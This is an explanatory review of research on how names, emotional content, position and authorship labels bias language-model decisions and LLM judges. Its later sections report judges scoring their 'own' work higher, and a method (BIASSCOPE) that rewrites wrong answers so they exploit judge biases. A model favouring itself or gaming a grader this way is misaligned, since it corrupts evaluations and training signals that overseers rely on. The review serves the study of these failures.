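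A model's scores vary even when the request stays the same. Haiku gave the same score on only 35% of repeated, identical requests. To show that names matter, researchers therefore have to show that scores vary more when the name changes than when the same request is repeated.

Suppose that names have no effect, and that a model's scores for one profile follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two scores for the same profile will differ by 4.5 points on average. But if the model scores the profile under six names, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 10.1 points on average, because six attempts offer more chances of an unusually high or low score. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

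10.1 / 4.5 ≈ 2.25

The result is the same for any standard deviation. Comparing the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs will therefore make names appear to matter 2.25 times as much as noise, even if they have no effect. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they found a ratio of about 2.4 and reported substantial disparity.

Yes/no decisions have the same problem. If a model answers yes to 10% of requests at random, two answers differ 18% of the time, but six answers are not all the same 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often. The researchers therefore compared the range across six names with the range expected from six repeated runs. The range across names was typically 0.88 times the expected range, so the names did not spread the scores more than noise would.

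This comparison can miss a small but consistent effect. If a model takes 2 points off every applicant in one group, the loss may only be detectable across all 24 profiles together. Morla and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores for each group and measured the range of the six averages. They then shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a range at least as large.

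They ran this test on 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. Four showed a reliable effect after correction for the number of tests, all in hiring. In these four, the standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, and the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Names that suggested a White man had the lowest average in all four. Two of the results came from Sonnet, one from Fable and one from Llama.

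The effect on interviews could be larger than these scores suggest. In one combination, Sonnet chose to interview 50% of applicants with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. But this was the most extreme of the 34 results and was based on only 24 profiles.

The test shows that the groups differ, but not which group truly ranks lowest. In Haiku's largest gap, which narrowly missed significance, Black men's names came last. Morla and colleagues note that White men's names came last in both the original hiring profiles and a set added later, and put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 36. That figure is right for a group named in advance, but the chance that the same group, whichever it was, would come last both times is 1 in 6.

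### The pronunciation check

White men's names may have scored lowest because they are relatively hard to pronounce, rather than because of sex or ethnicity. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers how easy the 30 names were to pronounce, expecting the White names to be easiest. The Black names were easiest, and the White men's names were second hardest of the six groups. They averaged 4.54, compared with 4.78 for the other five groups, on a scale where higher means easier. This explanation assumes that models, like people, judge hard-to-say names less favourably.

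The hardest name to pronounce was Geoffrey Schroeder. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, White men's names still came last in three of the four cases, and the effect grew in two, which is weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation. With only five names in each group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the particular names in it.

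The volunteers also inferred social status and birthplace from the names. They thought Black names suggested lower social status in 56% of ratings, but never thought so of White names. In 95% of ratings, they thought Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. An effect of such names is therefore a response to everything the names suggest, not to race alone.

### Earlier hiring audits

Similar experiments in 2024 used models that are now obsolete. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write more than two million emails telling job applicants whether they had succeeded. The prompts gave each applicant's first name but left the outcome to the model. In the main comparison of all five models, acceptance rates for the highest and lowest of six groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

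The smallest of these gaps, for Llama 2 70B, may be at least partly due to chance. With six groups and about 8,000 emails per group, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly a point between the highest and lowest groups. The larger gaps are harder to explain by chance, especially for the three models that wrote far more emails.

Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate for only three of the five models in that comparison, although An and colleagues describe them as uniformly lowest. GPT-3.5 accepted Hispanic men least often (24.5%) and Hispanic women most often (28.2%), so it cannot simply have disfavoured Hispanic names.

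*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on two tasks with the same 320 first names. When choosing one of eight equally qualified candidates, GPT-3.5 picked White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. When the models suggested a salary for one named candidate, they usually offered White men the most in occupations where offers clearly differed between groups. Even when the models also saw a biography, average offers differed by up to 5% between groups.

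### Names and wording on matched résumés

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had a male and a female version for each of six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. The models estimated a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions higher salaries on average. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between ethnic groups were much less consistent.

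The name was only part of what changed. Each version also had a title such as "Mr." or "Mrs.", pronouns, and descriptions that fit a stereotype, so the men might be "decisive" and the women "empathetic". To separate these cues, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined male names with female descriptions and the reverse. The total gap is then the sum of two effects. This table gives both, as a percentage of salary, for four of the models in the role of ordinary recruiter:

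| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

The figure of −0.41 for GPT-4o-mini is indistinguishable from zero. When the models acted as the senior expert, the name, title and pronouns reliably affected only Llama, while the descriptions affected all four models. This result does not show that a fairness instruction removes the effect of names, because the senior expert also had more experience and used a more structured method.

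### When position or content matters more

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave small open models sentences with a missing name, such as one about someone who had just turned 45, and asked which of two first names fitted better. The models preferred women's names to men's and names popular in the 1980s to names popular in the 2010s. But the order of the names mattered more than any of their attributes. The odds of choosing the first name listed were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model. Gender, the strongest attribute in four of the five models analysed, changed the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

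Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so it did not favour any group. An employer who showed a model applicants in the same order every time would not have this protection. The preference for older names may be partly sensible, because a first name is some evidence of age and several sentences were about a 45th birthday, retirement savings or a school reunion.

Other experiments found no effect of names. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models rate how likeable people seemed from detailed descriptions of their behaviour. Switching the gender of the names and pronouns in six profiles, such as changing Dominic to Dominique, left the average rating almost the same, at 4.22 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. The most and least likeable types of profile differed by about 4 points. Six profiles are too few to rule out a small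 effect, but any effect was far smaller than that of the descriptions.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | Hispanic men lowest for three of five models |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choose one of eight candidates | White women chosen most often in most occupations |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Suggest a salary from a name | White men usually highest |
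| Morla and colleagues | Score one applicant | White men lowest in all four reliable results |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary from a résumé | Men higher for all five models |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Rate likeability | No detectable effect of gender |

The task explains part of the disagreement. Nghiem and colleagues used the same models and names for both tasks, but the models favoured White women when choosing a candidate and White men when estimating a salary. Men earn more than women on average, so the salary estimates may reproduce a pattern in the training text. The choice of candidate does not follow the labour market in the same way. Of 30 occupations that the researchers could match with official statistics, half employed mostly men, but GPT-3.5 favoured women's names in 23 and Llama 3 in 22.

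Post-training may also push models away from well-known forms of discrimination, sometimes too far. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which models given realistic hiring details favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Overcorrection could explain why White men's names scored lowest in Morla and colleagues' study, but they offer no explanation and nobody has tested this one.

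How much a name affects a judgment depends on how clear the other evidence is. When An and colleagues described applicants as "highly qualified", Mistral accepted 98% to 99% of every group. It accepted 53% of White men and 43% of White women described as "somewhat qualified". A name has little effect when the decision is obvious, so a study with mostly clear cases will find less bias than one with mostly borderline cases.

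Researchers use different cues to represent the same group. Some change only a first name, while Keita and colleagues also changed titles, pronouns and descriptions. Their results suggest that hiding names would only partly solve the problem. If an employer removed the name, title and pronouns from these résumés, the descriptions would still produce a salary gap of 1% to 2.5% in favour of men when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter.

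## Feelings, hard-to-say names and judgments of risk

A word can also affect a judgment by making the thing it names seem good or bad overall. Someone who dislikes the word "nuclear" may rate a power station as more dangerous without knowing anything about its safety record. A language model could do something similar if it has learned which words and situations people find pleasant, and if this valence affects its answers to other questions. There is good evidence that models have learned this, but the evidence that it changes their decisions about risk is mixed. The effect seems to depend on how much the task leaves open.

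### What models have learned about good and bad

Models can accurately report valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something feels. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave five models words and photographs that people had rated in earlier studies. GPT-4o's valence ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.90 for words and 0.89 for one set of photographs. The correlations were lower for arousal, or how calm or excited something makes people feel, at 0.79 and 0.81. Repeated runs of a model also agreed with each other more than people do, so a model reproduces the average reaction but loses much of the variety around it. The human ratings have been public for years, and GPT-4o's training data may have included some of them.

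Models may also exaggerate the emotional colour of words. In *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025), three models gave three associations for each of 40 Slovenian words, half very positive and half very negative. The researchers looked up the valence of each association on a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). For negative words such as "danger" and "pain", people's associations averaged 0.37 and the models' 0.25 to 0.29. For positive words, two of the models were slightly more positive than people and the third was slightly less so. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that people often answer with a word's opposite, which pulls their average towards the middle, while models almost never do. The result is tentative because the study used only 40 words.

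Valence also appears in models' internal activity. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote one short story for each of nine emotion categories and had a model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged a language model's internal activity over the paraphrases of each story, then found the single direction along which the nine averages differed most. This direction separated good feelings from bad ones. When the researchers used it to score sentences from film reviews, a random positive sentence scored higher than a random negative one 83% of the time, although nobody had told the model which reviews were positive. They repeated the procedure on 14 models and found a clear valence direction in most, but not in three older, smaller ones.

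This does not show that a model has a concept of feeling good. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a much cruder method on stories about 12 emotions, written under instructions never to name the emotion. Each word had one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words it tends to appear with, and Barenholtz averaged these lists over a story, ignoring word order. For a typical emotion, a story about it scored higher for that emotion than a story about another one about 85% of the time. Stories about grief share a vocabulary even when none contains the word "grief", so a researcher can detect an emotion in a model's activity even if the model has only learned which words go together.

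For the study of bias, this objection matters less than it may seem, because a word association alone can distort a judgment if the model uses it. The better test, as in the rhyme experiments, is to change a model's internal activity and see whether its answers change.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a direction for each of 171 emotions, again from stories. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. They then steered the model by adding an emotion's direction to its internal state while it processed an activity. Adding "blissful" raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo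 scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77% of the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues also have some evidence against a purely word-based explanation. They gave the model a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the number of milligrams. Activity along the emotion directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

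### Good and bad feelings about a meaningless label

An activity like committing fraud already has a valence. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, instead attached valence to labels that meant nothing, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They told a model that it was in one zone or the other, six times each, and had it write a few sentences about its experience there. During the turns about one zone, they steered the model in a positive or negative direction. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Their measure of preference was

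margin = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to naming each zone. A margin above zero means that it prefers the steered zone.

Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the zone, but it also made the model write more cheerful descriptions, which could have influenced the choice. Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write everything without steering, then added the valence direction only while it reread the passages about one zone. The visible text was identical in every condition, and only the stored record of the model's internal activity differed. The preference still shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering. Random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects.

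This result was robust in five of the seven open models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In the one model with published versions from each stage of training, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. Parikh found that this stage also shifted models' brand recommendations most. Models may therefore learn about valence from ordinary text but learn to act on it mostly in post-training.

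The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zone. The models seem to have treated the valence as a fact about the place rather than a memory of how they had felt there. This is quite close to the affect heuristic, although the models were choosing a zone rather than judging how dangerous it was.

### Testing for the affect heuristic

If models use the affect heuristic, they should, like people, give lower benefit ratings to technologies they rate as riskier. Reading only about a technology's benefits should also shift their ratings of its risks, and reading only about its risks should shift their ratings of its benefits, as happens in people.

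In people, the size of the correlation depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Efendic and colleagues give −0.74 (interval −0.92 to −0.30) for the original experiment with reading passages. According to *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a study of illegal file-sharing, the original paper also found an average of only −0.12 across a wide range of behaviours. The file-sharing study found −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. A model with a correlation of −0.5 could therefore look more or less biased than people, depending on which human figure a researcher picked. A fair comparison would give people and models the same items and questions.

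In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), the correlation between perceived risk and benefit became stronger when people had to answer quickly. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) found that its strength also depended on cognitive reflection, roughly a person's tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. If models behave similarly, the correlation should be weaker when they reason before answering.

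Nobody seems to have published a direct test for either pattern in language models. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, tested GPT-3.5 for several other human biases and found them. For example, the model's average estimate of how many books a bartender owned was 21 after it was asked to think of a random number between 10 and 20, and 106 after it was asked to think of one between 100 and 200. But a model that shows one human bias may not show another.

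Such a test would require few resources. Researchers would need to ask about risk and benefit in separate conversations, since a model with its first answer in context may adjust the second to fit. They would also need the passages about risk or benefit, because a negative correlation alone could come from the many opinion surveys in the training text.

A test on models could separate the effect of valence from that of information, which Efendic and colleagues could not do with people. Researchers could steer an open model to make "food preservatives" more negative without adding any information. If the risk rating then rose and the benefit rating fell, valence would be the cause.

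### Emotional material and risky choices

More is known about whether emotional material changes how much risk a model takes. In an early experiment, *Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT scenarios designed to produce a positive, negative or neutral mood in people, then asked it about investments and helping others. GPT-4's answers differed between moods more clearly than GPT-3.5's did. Around the same time, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* that GPT-4 reported more anxiety after reading traumatic stories. But reported anxiety is weak evidence about decisions, because a model could write anxiously and still make the same choices.

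Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, ran a much more informative experiment on eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The models chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that was either good or bad. A good stock paid $10 three times out of four and lost $10 otherwise, and a bad stock had the opposite odds. The models did not know which kind of stock it was, but they saw its result after every choice, even when they chose the bond.

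This design has a correct answer. A good stock earns 0.75 × $10 − 0.25 × $10 = $5 on average, and a bad one loses $5. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is

$5*p* − $5(1 − *p*) = $10*p* − $5

which is more than $3 only if *p* is above 0.8. Starting from even odds, one $10 gain raises *p* to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9. A model that wants the most money should therefore buy the stock only when gains outnumber losses by at least two.

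Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a random image, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and asked what past events the image brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the image had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, positive images raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points compared with negative ones. This bias is clearly an error, because a random image carries no information about the stock. The models would have earned significantly more by acting on their own stated probabilities.

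Those probabilities stayed close to the correct values and hardly changed with the images. Zheng concludes that the models know the right answer but fail to act on it. That conclusion may be too strong, because the models normally gave their estimates at the end of each round, after seeing a new payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the image affected both the estimate and the choice. Asking for the estimate later, when the image was further back in the conversation, may therefore explain part of the apparent gap between belief and choice.

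Much of the images' effect seems to come from what the models write. Once Zheng accounted for how positive a model's written memories were, the image no longer had a reliable effect on the choice. Even with the same image, a model was more likely to buy the stock when it had written more cheerful memories. Similarly, in the zone experiment, a model's descriptions affected its later choice. In *Memory and Generative AI*, an earlier version of the investment study, Zheng (2025) reported that positive images made GPT-4o-mini only 5.81% more likely to choose the stock. That model chose after seeing an image, without writing memories first, so writing them may have strengthened the effect, although the two versions also used different models.

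Cheerful training text had a similar effect. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news or restaurant reviews that were either positive or negative:

| Extra training text | Stock choices after positive text | Stock choices after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 59% | 34% |
| Restaurant reviews | 51% | 42% |

Training on good financial news might reasonably lead a model to predict that stocks will do well. Restaurant reviews have no bearing on stocks, so the 9-point gap for those reviews is better evidence that valence spreads to unrelated decisions.

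The images had less effect on the GPT-5 models than on the older ones, and less when a model was more confident. Later models may be better at comparing the payoffs. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which includes choices between a gamble and a sure amount, offers some support for this. When the gamble was worth less on average, GPT-4o-mini still took it 54% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and four other models took it at most 10% of the time. An irrelevant image can much more easily change a model's choice if the model is choosing almost at random.

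### Feelings that models report but may not use

Marks and Vollberg did not try to put models in a good or bad mood. They asked whether the feelings a model reports about winning and losing money help to explain its choices. Ten models rated how they would feel about gains and losses of between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers fitted curves of this kind, separately for gains and losses:

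strength of feeling = *β* × amount^*ρ*

Here *β* sets how strong the feeling is overall, and *ρ* sets how quickly it grows with the amount. If *ρ* is 1, winning ten times as much feels ten times as good. For the two models studied most closely, *ρ* was about 0.16 to 0.20 when the models rated one amount at a time. At 0.2, winning ten times as much feels only 1.6 times as good. When the same models rated all the amounts together, *ρ* rose to 0.87 to 0.98, so the feelings became almost proportional to the money.

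The models also tended to rate gains as more intense than losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 or more about the highest possible rating, but rated losses of the same size at about −26. People, by contrast, rate gains and losses as about equally intense in this kind of task, and usually give losses about twice as much weight as gains when making choices.

Little of this carried over to the models' choices. Most models followed the average payoff fairly closely and gave gains and losses similar weight. Their own ratings of how outcomes would feel did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did. Ratings of single amounts may be a poor guide to choices, though, because choosing involves comparison, and comparison also changed the ratings. The results therefore show only that a model's reported feelings poorly predict the risks it will take, not that models keep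 feelings and decisions separate.

### When a rule decides the case

Emotional material had almost no effect in the largest experiment on official decisions. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models decide nine cases about loans, emergency care and university grades. Each case had 18 versions, for a total of 162 prompts.

One applicant wants to refinance a mortgage and has a credit score of 672, but the lender requires at least 680, so the model should refuse. In the emotional version, the prompt also contains a vivid account of the applicant's insecure housing and personal danger. In the neutral version, it contains a passage about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. The two passages are nearly the same length because a longer prompt might change the answer whatever it contained. Another version raises the score to 700 to check that the model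 changes its decision when the applicant qualifies.

Chun and Elkins compared the emotional and neutral versions with a measure called Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates in the two versions. The result was 0.003, which would raise the approval rate from 50% to 50.15% if half of the neutral applications succeeded. In human studies of similar effects, values range from 0.3 to 0.8, which would raise the rate to between 65% and 86%. The closest human parallel is jurors, who are still influenced by evidence that a judge has told them to disregard, with *h* between 0.30 and 0.45. The comparison is rough because nobody gave these nine cases to people.

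The models did change their answers when the facts changed. They made the right new decision 82% of the time overall, and 97% to 100% in the loan and medical cases tested this way. They did much worse on two university cases that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, mentioned the emotional story every time and dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rules.

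Explicit rules may explain the difference from the investment experiment. Once a model has compared 672 with 680, the rule leaves no room for sympathy to affect the decision. Zheng's models had no cut-off for turning a probability into a choice. Telling them to base their choices on their latest probability estimate did not remove the effect of the images, perhaps because they still had to decide what probability was high enough. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that asking models to make rational decisions reduces their biases, but a rule such as "buy only if the probability is above 0.8" would leave far less to judgment. Adding that rule to Zheng's experiment would be a good test of this explanation.

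To test several other explanations, Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore the story in some versions. In others, they removed the rules against using the story and placed it among the facts of the case. The largest shift was 2.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.8. All these versions kept the numerical thresholds and other deciding criteria, so the results show that the models did not need a warning to disregard the story, but not that they could disregard it without a clear rule.

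An emotional story may matter when the rules are less clear. Across three ambiguous cases, it raised approvals by 2.3 points, and in the one that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", it raised them by 8.2 points. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, but the interval for the student's case runs up to 17.9 points, so a large effect is possible. In a separate set of immigration cases, the shift was small but reliable, at 0.8 points on average and 6.1 points for Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models.

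The experiments differ in more than their rules. Zheng's models wrote emotional memories of their own, while Chun and Elkins's models only read someone else's story. To isolate the effect of rules, researchers would need to give the same models the same cases and stories in two versions, one with the credit threshold and one with only a request to judge whether the applicant is a good risk.

### Hard-to-pronounce names

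A name could also make something seem dangerous by being hard to say. In 2009 the psychologists Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz reported that people rated invented food additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as "Hnegripitrom", as more harmful than those with easier names, such as "Magnalroxate". They explained this by processing fluency, or how easy something is to process. People find familiar things easy to process and tend to think of them as safe, so they may take difficulty as a sign of danger.

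In 2017 Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka tested new sets of invented names and found that the effect did not generalise to them. The original experiment used only a few names, so the hard ones could easily have differed from the easy ones in other ways, such as looking more like the name of a poison. Testing more people does not solve this problem, because everyone sees the same names. So even if a model rated "Hnegripitrom" as more harmful, this would not show that it shares a general human bias. The rating might only reflect descriptions of the experiment in its training data.

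There seems to be no established test of whether language models judge things with hard-to-say names as riskier, although Morla and colleagues checked whether pronunciation could explain their results for applicants' names. A valid test would need many newly invented additives, with hard and easy names matched for length, number of tokens, pleasantness of their letters and resemblance to real chemicals. People would rate how hard each name is to say, and the model would judge the additives' risk in separate conversations that never mention pronunciation. To show an effect, the model would have to judge the additives with harder names as riskier across the whole set.

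## What this does to evaluations made by models

A cue that shifts a rating matters most when people act on the rating. Developers use model judges (language models that score, rank or choose) to grade other models' answers, and organisations use them to rank applicants or ideas. In 2026, leading economics journals began checking the technical quality of papers with Refine.ink, a tool built on language models. Model judges also supply training signals, often as reward models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that gives a response a single score instead of writing text.

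### When two options are almost equally good

A weak cue rarely rescues a bad answer, but it can easily decide between two good ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, use a logistic model like the one for name preferences, with added terms for quality and position:

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *κ*

Here *θ* is an option's quality, *x* is 1 if the option has the cue and 0 if not, *c* is the weight of the cue, and *κ* is the advantage of being listed first. When position has no effect, an option with the cue will usually beat a better option without it if the difference in quality is less than *c*.

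Suppose an option with a cue wins 60% of the time against an equally good option without it, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the option without the cue is slightly better and would otherwise win 55% of the time, the cue reverses the result by cutting that to 45%. If it is much better and would otherwise win 90% of the time, it still wins 86%. This fits the earlier hiring experiment, in which names mattered for "somewhat qualified" applicants but hardly at all for "highly qualified" ones.

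Near-ties between responses are common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100 and gave both responses in a pair the same score 59.8% of the time. When it compared the two directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. Where the separate scores had tied but one response was better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time. But a judge that almost always picks a winner will also pick one when the responses are equally good, and an irrelevant cue can then determine which one it picks.

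Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested whether the order of two summaries affects how models judge them. Four models compared summaries of the same news articles, all cut to about the same length. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. The researchers suggest that models rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better. Their evidence is indirect, because the pairs with changed verdicts were barely more alike in wording than the others.

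### One text under six filenames

*Same Text, Different Filename* shows how much an author's name in the filename can change models' ratings of the same text. Sergey Popov of Cardiff University used four of his own unpublished texts, including an exam answer, an overview of junior chess in Wales and an excerpt from a book. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model rated each text 152 times under each filename, giving 10,944 ratings.

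Popov reports differences between groups of filenames, and from these one can work out the average effect of each kind of name. This table shows the change in score compared with plain "Document":

| Name in the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
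| A rival model | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

Sergey's name raised the average score from all three judges. Models' names lowered the score from Gemini, barely changed it for GPT, and raised it for Claude. Popov concludes that Claude preferred models' names to human ones, but the comparison group included the plain filename, and Claude scored models' names no better or worse than Sergey's alone. No judge clearly favoured its own family. Chen's name lowered scores by at most 0.05 points compared with Sergey's.

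Every score fell between 2.5 and 6.8, so these effects are larger than they look on a ten-point scale. Effects on single texts were also much larger than the averages, and sometimes went in opposite directions. Claude scored the book excerpt 0.56 points lower when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but it scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for the exam answer and 0.35 points less for the book excerpt.

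Popov therefore split the bias into a persistent part, which is the same for every document, and a part that depends on the document:

persistent share = *s*ₚ² / (*s*ₚ² + *s*ᵈ²)

*s*ₚ is the standard deviation of the filenames' average effects, and *s*ᵈ is the standard deviation of the changes each document makes to those effects. For GPT, *s*ₚ was about 0.07 and *s*ᵈ about 0.06, and the persistent share was 57%. The share was 19% for Claude and 62% for Gemini.

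Four texts are too few to estimate these shares well, and the 95% interval for Claude is 10–88%. Popov therefore had models write 90 more texts and added two filenames, one with the name Catherine and one with only a version number. The shares hardly changed (64%, 18% and 63%), and the interval for Claude narrowed to 13–26%. In this experiment, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename contained a model's name than when it contained a human name.

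A journal could measure a persistent bias once and subtract it from every score, but it can't correct the rest this way because that part depends on how each new document interacts with each name. How a judge receives the file may also matter. In a check that used only one document, Claude gave the exam answer 0.69 points more under its own name when the prompt included the text and filename, but 0.28 points less when it opened an uploaded file.

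### Nationalities and "your own" work

A stated nationality can have a much larger effect than a name. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person from France" or another model. With no source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater.

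All four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. Grok 2 dropped by 14.2 points on international politics, and o3-mini by only 2.6. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

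Germani and Spitale argue that the models seem to be judging whether a statement fits the views they expect from its author, rather than showing hostility towards Chinese people. Similarly, Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". This explanation would account for the small effect of "Chen" in the filename study, since a surname gives little reason to expect good or bad writing. The models in the nationality study are also much older than those in the filename study.

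*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of attribution. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so judges could not identify them by their writing style. Judges scored the same set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model". All ten showed a bias in this direction. Without a label, the eight judges that made meaningful distinctions between sets showed no overall preference for their own after the researchers accounted for quality. The filename study found no such consistent effect, perhaps because Claude cannot tell from a file called "from_Claude" that it wrote the text.

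### An automated search for biases

Researchers usually test for biases they already suspect. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. Given pairs of right and wrong answers, a teacher model rewrites the wrong ones to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. A judge model then picks a winner in each pair and explains its choice. The teacher reads the explanations for the judge's mistakes and suggests new biases that could have caused them. It then rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to each suggested bias, and the program keeps the bias if the judge makes more mistakes than before.

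The program started from seven known biases and found between 14 and 48 in each of seven small open models. One bias was a preference for new or unusual information. Rewriting answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The counts are probably too high, because the program kept a bias if it increased errors by any amount, and a rewrite with no real effect would do that about half the time.

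Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder test of 1,178 pairs, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. They kept only pairs that fooled another model in both orders, so this figure does not describe ordinary use. They did not look for biases involving names or sounds, but the same method could find them if the teacher changed only names and left the answers unchanged.

### Why asking again does not help

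A natural response to an unreliable judge is to ask it many times and take the majority verdict. This works against noise, because random errors tend to cancel out. It does not work against a constant bias. If a cue wins 60% of choices between equals, the chance that it wins at least 13 of 25 independent comparisons is

Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(25−*k*), summed from *k* = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

A cue that wins 60% of single choices wins 68% of majority votes over 5 comparisons, about 85% over 25, and about 98% over 101. Repetition removes the noise that partly hid the bias, so with enough comparisons a slight preference determines almost every vote.

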